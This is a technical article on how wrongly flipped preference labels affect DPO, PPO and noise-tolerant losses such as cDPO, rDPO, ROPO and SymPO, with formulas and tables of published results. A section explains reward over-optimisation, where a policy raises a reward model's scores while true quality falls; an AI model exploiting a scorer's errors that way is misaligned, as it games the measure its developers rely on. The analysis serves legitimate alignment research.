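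Some of these options are available without a reward model. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies with a DPO-like method, each on a separate part of the data, then combine them to favour responses on which the policies agree. A single flipped pair can mislead only the policy trained on it. But if all annotators prefer long answers, that preference would be in every part of the data, and the policies would agree on it. The researchers' guarantees also cover only the tabular setting, a simplified case in which the model learns a separate value for each response and doesn't generalise between responses.

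### One label per pair and an unlimited margin

Most preference datasets record one final label for each pair. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed why this is a problem for DPO.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the right margin is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. But if the dataset contains the pair only once, the recorded preference for the winner is 100%, which corresponds to no finite margin. The DPO loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss. In the limit, the rejected response has a probability of zero.

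The coefficient $\beta$ can't prevent this, because an infinite margin requires moving infinitely far from the reference model at any $\beta$. The single label in this example will favour B one time in five, and the ideal DPO policy will then never give the correct answer. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) makes the same argument and describes the mistake as inferring certainty from a single recorded preference.

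Real training doesn't get that far because the weight on a pair falls as its margin grows, the policy shares its parameters across all pairs, and developers stop after a limited number of steps. These limits apply whether or not the label is right, and how well they work depends on the training settings.

A reward model trained on single labels has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is nevertheless more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which leaves it underfitted and keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty can then still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses is 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the chosen response by $e^4$, or about 55, however long reinforcement learning continues.

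Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the policy a finite target. It penalises the squared difference between the gap in log ratios and $1/(2\beta)$. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is a gap of 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 148. A flipped label still pulls the policy towards the wrong response, but only until the gap reaches the target. The experiments comparing IPO with DPO used small problems with a handful of possible actions, so they illustrate the argument but don't measure how much the effect matters in language models.

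### Telling flipped pairs from correct ones

If wrong labels stood out during training, a developer could remove them. Researchers who train image classifiers often do this. A photo of a cat labelled "dog" tends to have a high loss, because the classifier has seen many correctly labelled cats.

Liang and colleagues argue that DPO makes it difficult to tell flipped labels from correct ones by their loss, because many preferences are close to even. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the better response in each of two pairs, but the first pair is labeled correctly and the second has its label flipped. If 30% of all labels are flipped, the best possible DPO solution gives each better response a 54% chance of winning, so it assigns 54% to the correct label and 46% to the flipped one. If a model still in training is off by four percentage points on each pair, both labels can have a probability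 of 50% and the same loss.

In general, the model's error $\delta$ must satisfy

$$\delta<\frac{1-2\eta}{2}\,\big(P_1+P_2-1\big),$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the true chances that people prefer the better response in each pair. For two pairs with a clear winner, at 95%, the permitted error rises from 4 to 18 points. Filtering by loss should therefore catch flips on easy pairs, such as an obvious slip of the mouse, long before it catches flips on close ones. Flips on close pairs also do less harm, because nearly as many people prefer the other response anyway.

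This limit comes from the loss, so it also applies to a reward model. But a developer can check a trained reward model's losses for suspicious pairs before training the policy. With DPO, the developer would have to train a policy to find those pairs, then discard that policy and start again. *ROPO* instead alternates between training and filtering, with a modified loss that gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions.

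### Does a reward model smooth out noise?

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* states that a separate reward model can learn general preferences and apply them to new kinds of data, "effectively smoothing out noisy labels". The survey adds that DPO overfits the recorded pairs and is highly sensitive to noise.

The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The titles of the two papers that the survey cites for smoothing refer to preferences outside the training distribution, not to wrong labels. Elsewhere, the survey reports that Lin and colleagues found DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred response about as accurately as an explicit reward model on familiar data, but was 3% less accurate on average across five unfamiliar settings. That finding is about generalisation, which is different from resistance to wrong labels. A model could generalise well to new topics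 and still learn every flipped label, or average out the flipped labels and fail on new topics.

"Smoothing" can also refer to several mechanisms. In one, correct labels on similar pairs outweigh a few flipped ones. DPO does this too, as the balance between the weights shows. In another, an underfitted reward model keeps its scores finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a good theoretical reason to expect this, but the benefit comes from stopping early or regularising, and a developer can do both with DPO. The third mechanism, sampling, does need a scorer. PPO learns from the scores of many new responses instead of from one recorded choice, so an error in a single label matters only if the reward model generalises it to those responses.

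If smoothing were the main advantage of RLHF, PPO should beat DPO by the widest margin on the noisiest data. Ivison and colleagues trained with both algorithms on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which allows a crude check. Cleanlab flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 6% of UltraFeedback as probably mislabelled. PPO's lead was 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on UltraFeedback, so it was smaller on the dataset with more flagged labels. These results don't support the claim, but two datasets are too few to refute it, especially since the format of HH-RLHF probably inflates its share of flagged labels.

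The claim that reward models smooth noise is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs a side-by-side test of RLHF and DPO. A proper test would flip a growing share of labels in one dataset, train with both methods each time and compare how fast the results decline. Gao, Alon and Metzler's noise experiments used only DPO, and Liang and colleagues also concentrate on methods that train directly on preference pairs.

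### When the policy exploits the reward model's errors

Pan and colleagues make nearly the opposite claim. They write that a reward model tends to memorise wrong labels and that reinforcement learning then amplifies the errors. They support the first half with a formula for the expected training loss on an input $x$ whose label is wrong with probability $\rho(x)$:

$$(1-\rho(x))\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\rho(x)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}.$$

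They conclude that ordinary training forces the model to fit wrong labels because the second term rewards agreement with them, but this doesn't follow from the formula alone. If 20% of the labels on an input are wrong and the model uses the logistic loss, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%. The model then still prefers the correct label, though less strongly, and hasn't memorised the errors. Memorisation happens when a large model sees each input only once or a few times and has enough capacity to fit the individual label. This is common in practice, but it is a separate assumption. Their formula also applies to ratings of single responses rather than pairs.

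The second half of the claim is better supported. Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers contain a flaw, and that the reward model wrongly scores those answers above all others. If a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer will be flawed 15% of the time. With 256 answers, it will be flawed 92% of the time. The reward model has not changed, but choosing the highest score from more answers selects its errors more often. PPO has the same effect gradually, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

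In reward over-optimisation, the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2022. The KL penalty slows it by limiting how far the policy can move, but this also limits what the policy can learn from accurate scores.

One response is to ignore scores that are probably unreliable. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten answers to each of 164 programming problems and compared the reward model's scores with how often the answers were correct. Very high and very low scores predicted correctness better than middling ones. They therefore changed PPO to train only on the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring answer sampled for each problem.

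To choose between filters, Zhang and colleagues grouped answers with similar scores and measured how well a straight line through the groups predicted correctness, using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect fit. $R^2$ was 0.89 without a filter, 0.95 when they kept the best and worst answers, and 0.45 when they kept only the best. Part of that difference is a statistical effect, since $R^2$ tends to drop when scores lie in a narrow range, even if the reward model is no less accurate there. The results after training are more persuasive. They report gains of 7.9% on HumanEval and 0.7% on MBPP, two sets of programming problems, and 10.0% on a harder set from LeetCode contests.

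A developer can't work out from these gains how much harm wrong labels did. The paper attributes inaccurate reward models partly to incorrect and ambiguous preferences, but also to poor generalisation and a mathematical model that doesn't represent human preferences well, and cleaner labels wouldn't address those other two causes.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no reward model to exploit. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible responses, in which the data compare only the first two and the reference model never produces the third. DPO can minimise its loss by giving the rejected response a probability of zero. The loss is then the same whether the policy always produces the chosen response or produces it 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time. PPO can't learn the second policy, because its KL penalty applies to the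 responses the policy actually produces and is infinite for one that the reference model never produces.

The example shows what can happen under the DPO loss, but not how often it does. Real language models give almost every response some probability, and the training data cover many prompts. Still, DPO can produce a bad policy from perfectly labelled pairs if those pairs leave out the kind of answer that the policy drifts towards.

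### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison, because they also varied the data. They started from Tülu 2 each time and trained it on five datasets, using the same examples for DPO and PPO. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8 across their benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
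| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. With either algorithm, the gap between the best and worst datasets was 6.3 points, nine times PPO's average lead. Across 14 datasets, average scores with DPO ranged from 51.5 for Chatbot Arena (2024) to 61.0 for UltraFeedback. The researchers conclude that better preference data brings the largest improvement, followed by the choice of algorithm.

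This gives some support to the claim that label quality sets the limit, but doesn't settle it, because the datasets differ in much more than their labels. They have different prompts and responses, people labelled some and language models labelled others, and the full versions range from 7,000 to 500,000 examples. The low end of the range of DPO averages also comes mostly from one category, safety. After DPO on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, the model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, while its instruction following improved. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the DPO averages range from 56.2 to 61.0.

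A narrower comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because it kept the dataset size the same and changed only the rule for choosing the winner. UltraFeedback contains an overall score for each response and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Preferences based on the overall score gave an average of 60.3, and those based on the mean of the separate scores gave 61.0. That 0.7-point improvement is as large as PPO's average advantage, but smaller than PPO's advantage on UltraFeedback. On this evidence, choosing a better dataset matters far more than changing the algorithm, but relabelling a good dataset may not.

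The algorithm also affected how much the data reduced safety. Training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO, about half as large a drop from the same labels. This result accounts for PPO's average safety lead of 2.3 points, because the two algorithms scored within a point of each other on the other four datasets.

PPO also led DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, though it was 2.5 points worse in truthfulness. Its gains here don't look like resistance to noise. PPO-trained models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step. They could develop that habit because they generated new answers during training, whereas DPO could only learn from the answers in the data.

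Rafailov and colleagues found a small advantage for DPO on summaries, but this needn't conflict with PPO's lead here. The tasks, models and implementations differed, and Ivison and colleagues found that PPO depends on careful tuning of the KL penalty. Surveys from 2025 still rely on these older experiments. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, report that DPO can match or beat PPO on tasks such as sentiment control and summarisation, both tested in the original DPO paper. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* recommends DPO where resources are limited and preferences are clear, and classic RLHF for open-ended tasks and complex reasoning. Tülu 2 is small and old by 2026 standards, so a difference of less than one point may not carry over to current models.

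### How online DPO brings a scorer back

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed dataset. The current policy writes two or more responses to a prompt, a person or an automated judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on the new pair before it writes the next responses. The policy therefore learns from fresh responses again, as it does in PPO. However, the responses must be labeled as training runs, which is usually too fast for people.

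*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes several solutions. Each makes a different kind of wrong label likely.

| Method | How it chooses the winner | Likely source of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| OAIF | A stronger language model judges the pair | The judge's biases, such as a taste for its own style |
| Self-Rewarding | The policy judges its own responses | Mistakes that the policy can neither avoid nor recognise |
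| PCO | A reward model scores the responses | Errors in the reward model |
| SPIN | A human-written answer always beats the policy's | Prompts where the policy's answer is better |

When a reward model or a judge labels the pairs, the developer can again test and replace the source of the labels. Over-optimisation also returns, because the policy keeps producing responses and learning from the ones the scorer overrates. The labelling errors also become systematic. A tired annotator may mislabel one pair and not the next, but a reward model that overrates confident answers will do so in every round.

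Turning scores into labels also loses information. Suppose the reward model scores two responses 1.1 and 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first has only a 52% chance of being preferred, and PPO would treat the two almost equally. Online DPO, however, labels the first as the winner. If the same two kinds of response come up again, the first kind wins every time, so the labels are unanimous and the loss again pushes the margin to grow without limit. OPTune, one method in the survey, reduces this problem by multiplying each pair's loss by the logistic function of the score gap. With a scaling factor of 1, a gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.52 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

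Online training is also slower. *OPTune* found that generating responses takes about 70% of the training time, so its method regenerates only the low-scoring ones. In its basic form, *WPO* (2024) generates no new responses and instead gives more weight to existing pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Its best results came from combining existing pairs with the policy's own responses, and these were more useful as rejected examples than as chosen ones. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a mistake does little good if the policy would never have made it. By the same reasoning, a flipped label does more harm on the policy's own responses than on an old pair, because it discourages a good answer that the policy was likely to give.

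## How much do wrong labels cost, and can a noise-tolerant loss make up for them?

A developer who learns that a fifth of a dataset's labels are wrong can pay for corrections, collect more labels, or keep the data and train with a loss designed to tolerate errors. Changing the loss is cheapest because it takes only a few lines of code and no annotators. How well it works depends on how much information the flipped labels destroy.

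### The price of a random flip

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B. If we count a label for A as +1 and a label for B as −1, the average label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Now flip each label with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. The average shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, so a flip rate of 20% reduces it to 0.36. The sampling error of an average over $n$ labels shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. To measure the weaker signal with the same relative precision, a developer therefore needs more labels by a factor of

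$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

| Flip rate | Signal left | Labels needed | What 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many | 64,000 clean labels |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 36,000 |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 16,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 4,000 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for preference training. They bounded the gap in reward between the trained policy and the best possible one, and found that the bound grows in proportion to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The proof needs several assumptions:

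- Every label flips with the same probability, and the developer knows it.
- The true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Training adjusts only the last layer of the language model, on top of fixed features.
- The responses in the data cover all the features that matter.

For a full neural network, the paper's bound on the parameter error contains a term that doesn't disappear with more data. The factor of 2.8 at a 20% flip rate also comes from comparing two upper bounds, so the exact factor can differ. In the 80:20 example it is 3.8, because flips make the labels more variable as well as weakening the signal.

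### Why flip experiments disagree

The formula converts flipped labels into an equivalent loss of data, but it doesn't predict how much worse the trained model will be. If 36,000 clean labels are already plenty, flipping 20% of 100,000 labels will hardly matter. Several groups have measured the damage directly by flipping labels and training with DPO, and their results differ widely.

As the opening section described, Gao and colleagues found small performance declines at noise rates below 30% and very large ones above 40%. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found a moderate decline. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, found almost no decline, even with three quarters of the labels flipped. Liang and colleagues measured one of the steepest declines, on summaries of Reddit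 posts.

| Study | Model | Source of the "clean" labels | Judge | Result with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large, 0.8B | An 11B reward model | The same reward model, against the starting model | Win rate falls 20–30 points per further 10 points of noise above 40% |
| Nishimori and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3B | HH-RLHF as released | GPT-4o-mini, against a reference response | 84.5% falls to 79.6% at 40% flips |
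| Liang and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B | Reddit summaries as released | GPT-4, against the dataset's chosen summary | 56.8% falls to 35.2% at 40% flips |
| Devanathan and colleagues | Zephyr, 7B | Human annotators | GPT-4 scores on MT-Bench | 6.72 falls to 6.58 at 75% flips |

The flat MT-Bench scores are the easiest to explain. The model scored 6.75 before preference training and 6.72 after DPO on the unflipped human labels, so those labels had given it no measurable benefit that flips could remove. Devanathan and colleagues also trained on labels from GPT-4-Turbo, and the model scored 6.99 with the original labels and 7.08 with half of them flipped. Labels with a 50% flip rate contain no information about which response is better. If they produce the same score as the originals, the experiment can't show how much label quality matters.

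Training settings probably contributed. By the end of training on the human labels, the average loss had fallen to 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 97% for each recorded label. The model had nearly memorized the labels, but its answers to MT-Bench questions had not improved. Tuning $\beta$ raised the score with unflipped human labels to 7.18, but the researchers ran most of the flip experiments at the default setting.

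The choice of judge also makes a large difference. Gao and colleagues used one reward model both to determine which labels were correct and to judge the results, so anything the policy failed to learn from the labels lowered its win rate. They compared the policy with its own starting point. Nishimori and colleagues compared theirs with a fixed reference response, and their main results don't include the starting model's win rate. If that rate was 78%, DPO with the original labels added 6.5 points, and flipping labels removed three quarters of that gain. If it was 50%, flipping labels removed only a seventh of the gain.

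The labels that researchers call clean can also contain errors. If a share $e_0$ of the original labels is wrong, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ bring the total to

$$e_0+\varepsilon-2e_0\varepsilon.$$

When 25% of the labels are wrong from the start, flipping 40% of all labels at random leaves 45% wrong. An HH-RLHF experiment reported as covering 0% to 40% noise may therefore really cover 25% to 45%. Because of this hidden noise, the result at "0%" understates what correct labels could achieve. The hidden noise doesn't explain the mild decline on HH-RLHF, however, because the curve that Gao and colleagues measured is steepest between 25% and 45%.

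The task matters at least as much as model size. Wrong labels badly damaged the smallest model, but also the two 7-billion-parameter models that Liang and colleagues trained on summaries. Those two models lost 13 and 22 points on the summaries but only 6 to 8 on UltraFeedback. The number of passes through the data matters as well. With 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, DPO on the summaries generally did worse after a second or third pass than after the first, which is consistent with the model first learning what the pairs have in common and later memorising individual labels.

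Only Gao and colleagues knew the true noise rate, because they generated the correct labels themselves. Their curve is the best available evidence of how performance changes as noise increases, though their model was very small by 2026 standards. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the trained policy beat its starting point more than half the time, but did harm at 50%. This is roughly what the formula predicts for a large dataset, where the first wrong labels mostly remove surplus information and the model suffers when little information is left.

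### cDPO and rDPO on one pair

Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on a pair, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the response that the label calls better. If the label is wrong, the loss should have been $\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, hedges between the two possibilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

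The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m)-(1-\varepsilon)$, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or about 1.4 when $\varepsilon=0.2$. In ordinary DPO, a single label pushes the margin towards infinity. This loss gives the margin a finite target instead, but the target is the same for an obvious pair as for a close one.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO is biased, because its average over all possible flips differs from the DPO loss on the true label. They construct a loss without this bias. Take a combination $a\,\ell(m)+b\,\ell(-m)$. A true label survives with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flips with probability $\varepsilon$, and a flip exchanges the two terms. For the average to equal $\ell(m)$, the coefficients must satisfy

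$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a+\varepsilon\,b=1,\qquad \varepsilon\,a+(1-\varepsilon)\,b=0.$$

Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives robust DPO (rDPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the policy has reached a margin of 1 in favour of the correct answer A in the Everest pair, and the flip rate is 0.2. The DPO loss is $\ell(1)=0.313$ if the annotator chose A and $\ell(-1)=1.313$ if the annotator chose B. With A chosen, the cDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513, and the rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6 = −0.020. With B chosen, the cDPO loss is 1.113 and the rDPO loss is 1.647. The average rDPO loss over the two possible choices is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the DPO loss on the correct label.

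Each loss affects the policy through the weight it gives a pair in an update. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from DPO's weight, and rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to it. The last column of the table is 80% of the weight of a correct label minus 20% of the weight of a flipped one.

| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label | Average push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.07 |
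| cDPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | +0.27 |

With correct labels only, DPO would push towards A with a weight of 0.27. rDPO restores this weight, while cDPO pushes the margin down. On data with 20% flips, DPO settles at a margin of 1.4 and cDPO at 0.75, because the flips already make the preference look weaker than it is and cDPO weakens it further. This extra weakening is useful only if the policy would otherwise memorise individual labels.

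The drawback of rDPO is that its loss is more variable than DPO's. It gives a flipped label more weight than DPO does, so the correct labels have to outweigh it. At a margin of 1, the standard deviation of the rDPO loss caused by flips is 0.67 at a 20% flip rate and 2.4 at 40%. The weight also never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.33 at a 20% flip rate, however large the margin becomes. If the policy memorises pairs separately, rDPO will therefore keep pushing a mislabelled pair in the wrong direction.

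Correcting the average does not recover the information lost to wrong labels. When 40% of the labels are flipped, rDPO needs 25 times as much data as it would with clean labels, according to its own theory.

### Losses that need no flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, a class known from image classification. A loss $s$ is symmetric if $s(m)+s(-m)$ always equals some constant $K$. Averaged over random flips, it becomes

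$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s(m)+\varepsilon\,s(-m)=\varepsilon K+(1-2\varepsilon)\,s(m).$$

Label flips add a constant to the loss and rescale the rest, so the same policy minimises the loss with and without them, and the developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$. Unlike DPO's logistic loss, the sigmoid loss $s(m)=\sigma(-m)$ is symmetric, with $K=1$. SymPO replaces the logistic loss with a symmetric one.

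A model trained with a symmetric loss learns which response people prefer but not how strongly. Under the sigmoid loss, for example, the ideal policy is the same whether people prefer a response 55:45 or 95:5, and it never produces the less popular one. Nishimori and colleagues prove that ranking the responses correctly is enough to improve on the starting model, given unlimited data. But if the 45% want something different, training with this loss discards their preference as though it were noise.

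ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps some of the DPO loss for this reason. Its loss is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(m)+\alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big],$$

with $\alpha=14$ in the main experiments, so the symmetric part dominates. When the policy contradicts a label by a margin of 1, ROPO gives the pair a weight of 0.87, and when it contradicts the label by 4, the weight drops to 0.31. DPO's weight rises from 0.73 to 0.98. After each round of training, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. It then has the policy write new responses to the discarded prompts, pairs them with the old responses, labels the old ones as better, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. In one test on summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss were flipped, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss.

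Dr. DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, leaves the loss on each pair alone and changes how training averages over pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

This multiplies each pair's DPO weight by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, up to a common factor. At a margin of 1 and $\beta'=1$, a correct label gets a weight of 0.73 × 0.27 and a flipped one gets 0.27 × 0.73. These are equal, so the more common label determines the direction of the update. At $\beta'=0.5$ the correct label gets 2.7 times the weight of the flipped one, and as $\beta'$ grows the method approaches DPO. Wu and colleagues describe this as preparing for the worst case among datasets similar to the recorded one, although the formula gives more weight to pairs that the policy already agrees with. They report better results than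 DPO with and without flips.

ROPO and Dr. DPO both use the policy's own margins to flag suspicious labels. This works if most labels on similar pairs are right. As with the label-checking tool Cleanlab, a bias that most annotators share can make the correct labels look suspicious.

### Gains over plain DPO

The next table compares the methods with 40% of labels flipped at random, the level at which a noise-tolerant loss should help most. The DPO column gives the win rate, and the other columns give each method's difference from DPO in percentage points. The first row, from Chowdhury and colleagues, instead uses the average reward for positive film reviews, multiplied by 100. The two Llama 3.2 rows come from Nishimori and colleagues, and the rest come from Liang and colleagues.

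| Data and model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 88 | −5 | +11 | – | – |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3.2 3B | 79.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.6 (loss only) | +2.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +2.9 (loss only) | +5.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | 82.7 | −23.8 | +0.6 | +5.0 | – |
| UltraFeedback, Llama 2 7B | 54.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +12.7 | – |
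| Summaries, Mistral 7B | 49.6 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +26.2 | – |
| Summaries, Llama 2 7B | 35.2 | +7.8 | +10.8 | +44.0 | – |

In six of the seven rows, cDPO brings little or no improvement or makes results worse, and other experiments show a similar pattern. Liang and colleagues tested six combinations of model and dataset without added flips, and cDPO scored below DPO in five. Devanathan and colleagues found that cDPO's MT-Bench score fell to 5.38 with 75% of the human labels flipped, while DPO's stayed at 6.58. Tuning $\beta$ for both methods at a 5% flip rate didn't close the gap.

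The results for rDPO are less consistent. On the film reviews, it matched DPO trained on unflipped labels. That task suits rDPO because all pairs share one simple criterion and the researchers had removed pairs whose scores were close. On Llama 3.2, rDPO brought no gain at any flip rate, even though Nishimori and colleagues set it to the exact rate. With no added flips, the formulas for DPO and rDPO are identical, yet their results still differed by 0.1 points, so differences of that size are chance. Liang and colleagues found that rDPO improved results on all six combinations at 40% flips, but lowered them by 0.6 to 3.6 points on all six when they added no flips.

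The flip rate of a real dataset is unknown, so a developer has to try several values. Chowdhury and colleagues did this on HH-RLHF as released, and a rate of 10% worked best. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for cDPO. This is the best evidence that rDPO can help with real labels, although it comes from the group that invented the method.

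ROPO had the largest gains, but they may not come from its loss. When no labels were deliberately flipped, ROPO beat DPO on summaries by 16 points with Mistral and 22 with Llama 2. Liang and colleagues conclude that the original labels were very noisy. But ROPO also gives the policy new pairs during training, and fresh responses from the policy can help even when every label is right.

In their breakdown for Mistral on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the noise-tolerant loss alone added 3.7 points to DPO's win rate, filtering added another 1.7, and the new pairs lowered it by 0.4. The loss helped more than filtering here, although the researchers call filtering the most effective component. With no added flips, the loss alone lowered the win rate by 1.4 points.

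The film-review experiment also included PPO, so it is a small test of whether a separate reward model reduces the effect of wrong labels. With the original labels, DPO and PPO both scored 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO scored 0.88 and PPO 0.78. Training the reward model with the conservative loss raised PPO's score to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94. The experiment covers only one flip rate on one easy task, but it doesn't support the idea that a reward model by itself protects the policy from noise.

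The sigmoid loss improved results most consistently, with gains on both datasets at every flip rate that Nishimori and colleagues tested. But it did not fully make up for the wrong labels, since its score on HH-RLHF fell from 85.8% with no added flips to 82.1% with 40%. These results also come from one group using one small model, and a single language model judged them all.

### When the chance of an error depends on the content

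The theory behind cDPO and rDPO assumes that an annotator is equally likely to mislabel any pair. In practice, annotators mislabel some pairs more often than others, for example when the two responses are similar or when a mistake is hard to find.

Gao and colleagues simulated errors of this kind as well as random ones. In one version, an annotator became less reliable as the two responses got closer in quality. In another, the annotator saw each response's quality with some random error. At the same overall noise rate, both kinds of error did about as much harm as random flips but were much easier to reduce. They discarded every pair in which their reward model gave the better response less than an 80% chance of winning. This removed more than half of the data and still improved the result at every noise rate. It didn't help against random flips, because the discarded pairs were no more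 likely to be mislabelled than the rest. Stronger regularisation, through a larger $\beta$ or dropout, generally didn't help against any of the three types of noise.

A developer can't copy this filter exactly, because it used the reward model that had defined the correct labels. A filter that used an imperfect reward model would lose some of the benefit.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts it from the length of the responses, how surprising the text is to the language model, and the policy's implicit rewards. If $p=\sigma(m)$ is the policy's probability that the recorded label is right, the loss is

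$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big].$$

This is the exact likelihood of a label that may have flipped. With one rate for all pairs, cDPO is an upper bound on it. The weight of a pair in the update is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x}\,(1-p).$$

At a margin of 1, a correct label gets a weight of 0.18 if the estimated flip probability is 20%, but only 0.04 if it is 45%. At 50% the pair has no influence, and above 50% the update favours the response the annotator rejected.

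Training alternates between updating the flip estimates and updating the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip probabilities converge if the policy's preferences are accurate. Neither result shows that the two will correct each other if both start out wrong.

The features also limit which errors FA-DPO can represent, because they are averages and absolute differences, which stay the same if the two responses are swapped. FA-DPO can learn that annotators make more mistakes when one response is much longer than the other, but not that those mistakes favour the longer one, so a length bias remains in the labels.

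Nishimori and colleagues show that an annotator who makes more mistakes when the first response is better has the same effect on the loss as one who makes mistakes at a single average rate, because the order of a pair is arbitrary. This argument works for an annotator who favours the response on the left when positions are shuffled, but it doesn't safely extend to another of their examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over those of an older model.

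Suppose 40% of annotators would prefer GPT-4's answer on some kind of question if they judged carefully, and 40% of the rest choose it anyway because they like its style. GPT-4's answer then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the labels. A model trained with a symmetric loss follows the majority, so it learns the wrong order. The researchers list content-dependent errors as a limitation of their theory. A loss designed for random flips does not correct these errors, just as it does not correct the length bias described earlier.

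### Where annotation effort should go

No loss reliably recovers the information that flipped labels destroy, so a developer still has to decide how to spend the annotation budget. By the sample-size formula, lowering the flip rate from 20% to 10% is worth as much as collecting 1.8 times as many labels. It is therefore worth paying up to 80% more per label for annotators who make half as many random mistakes.

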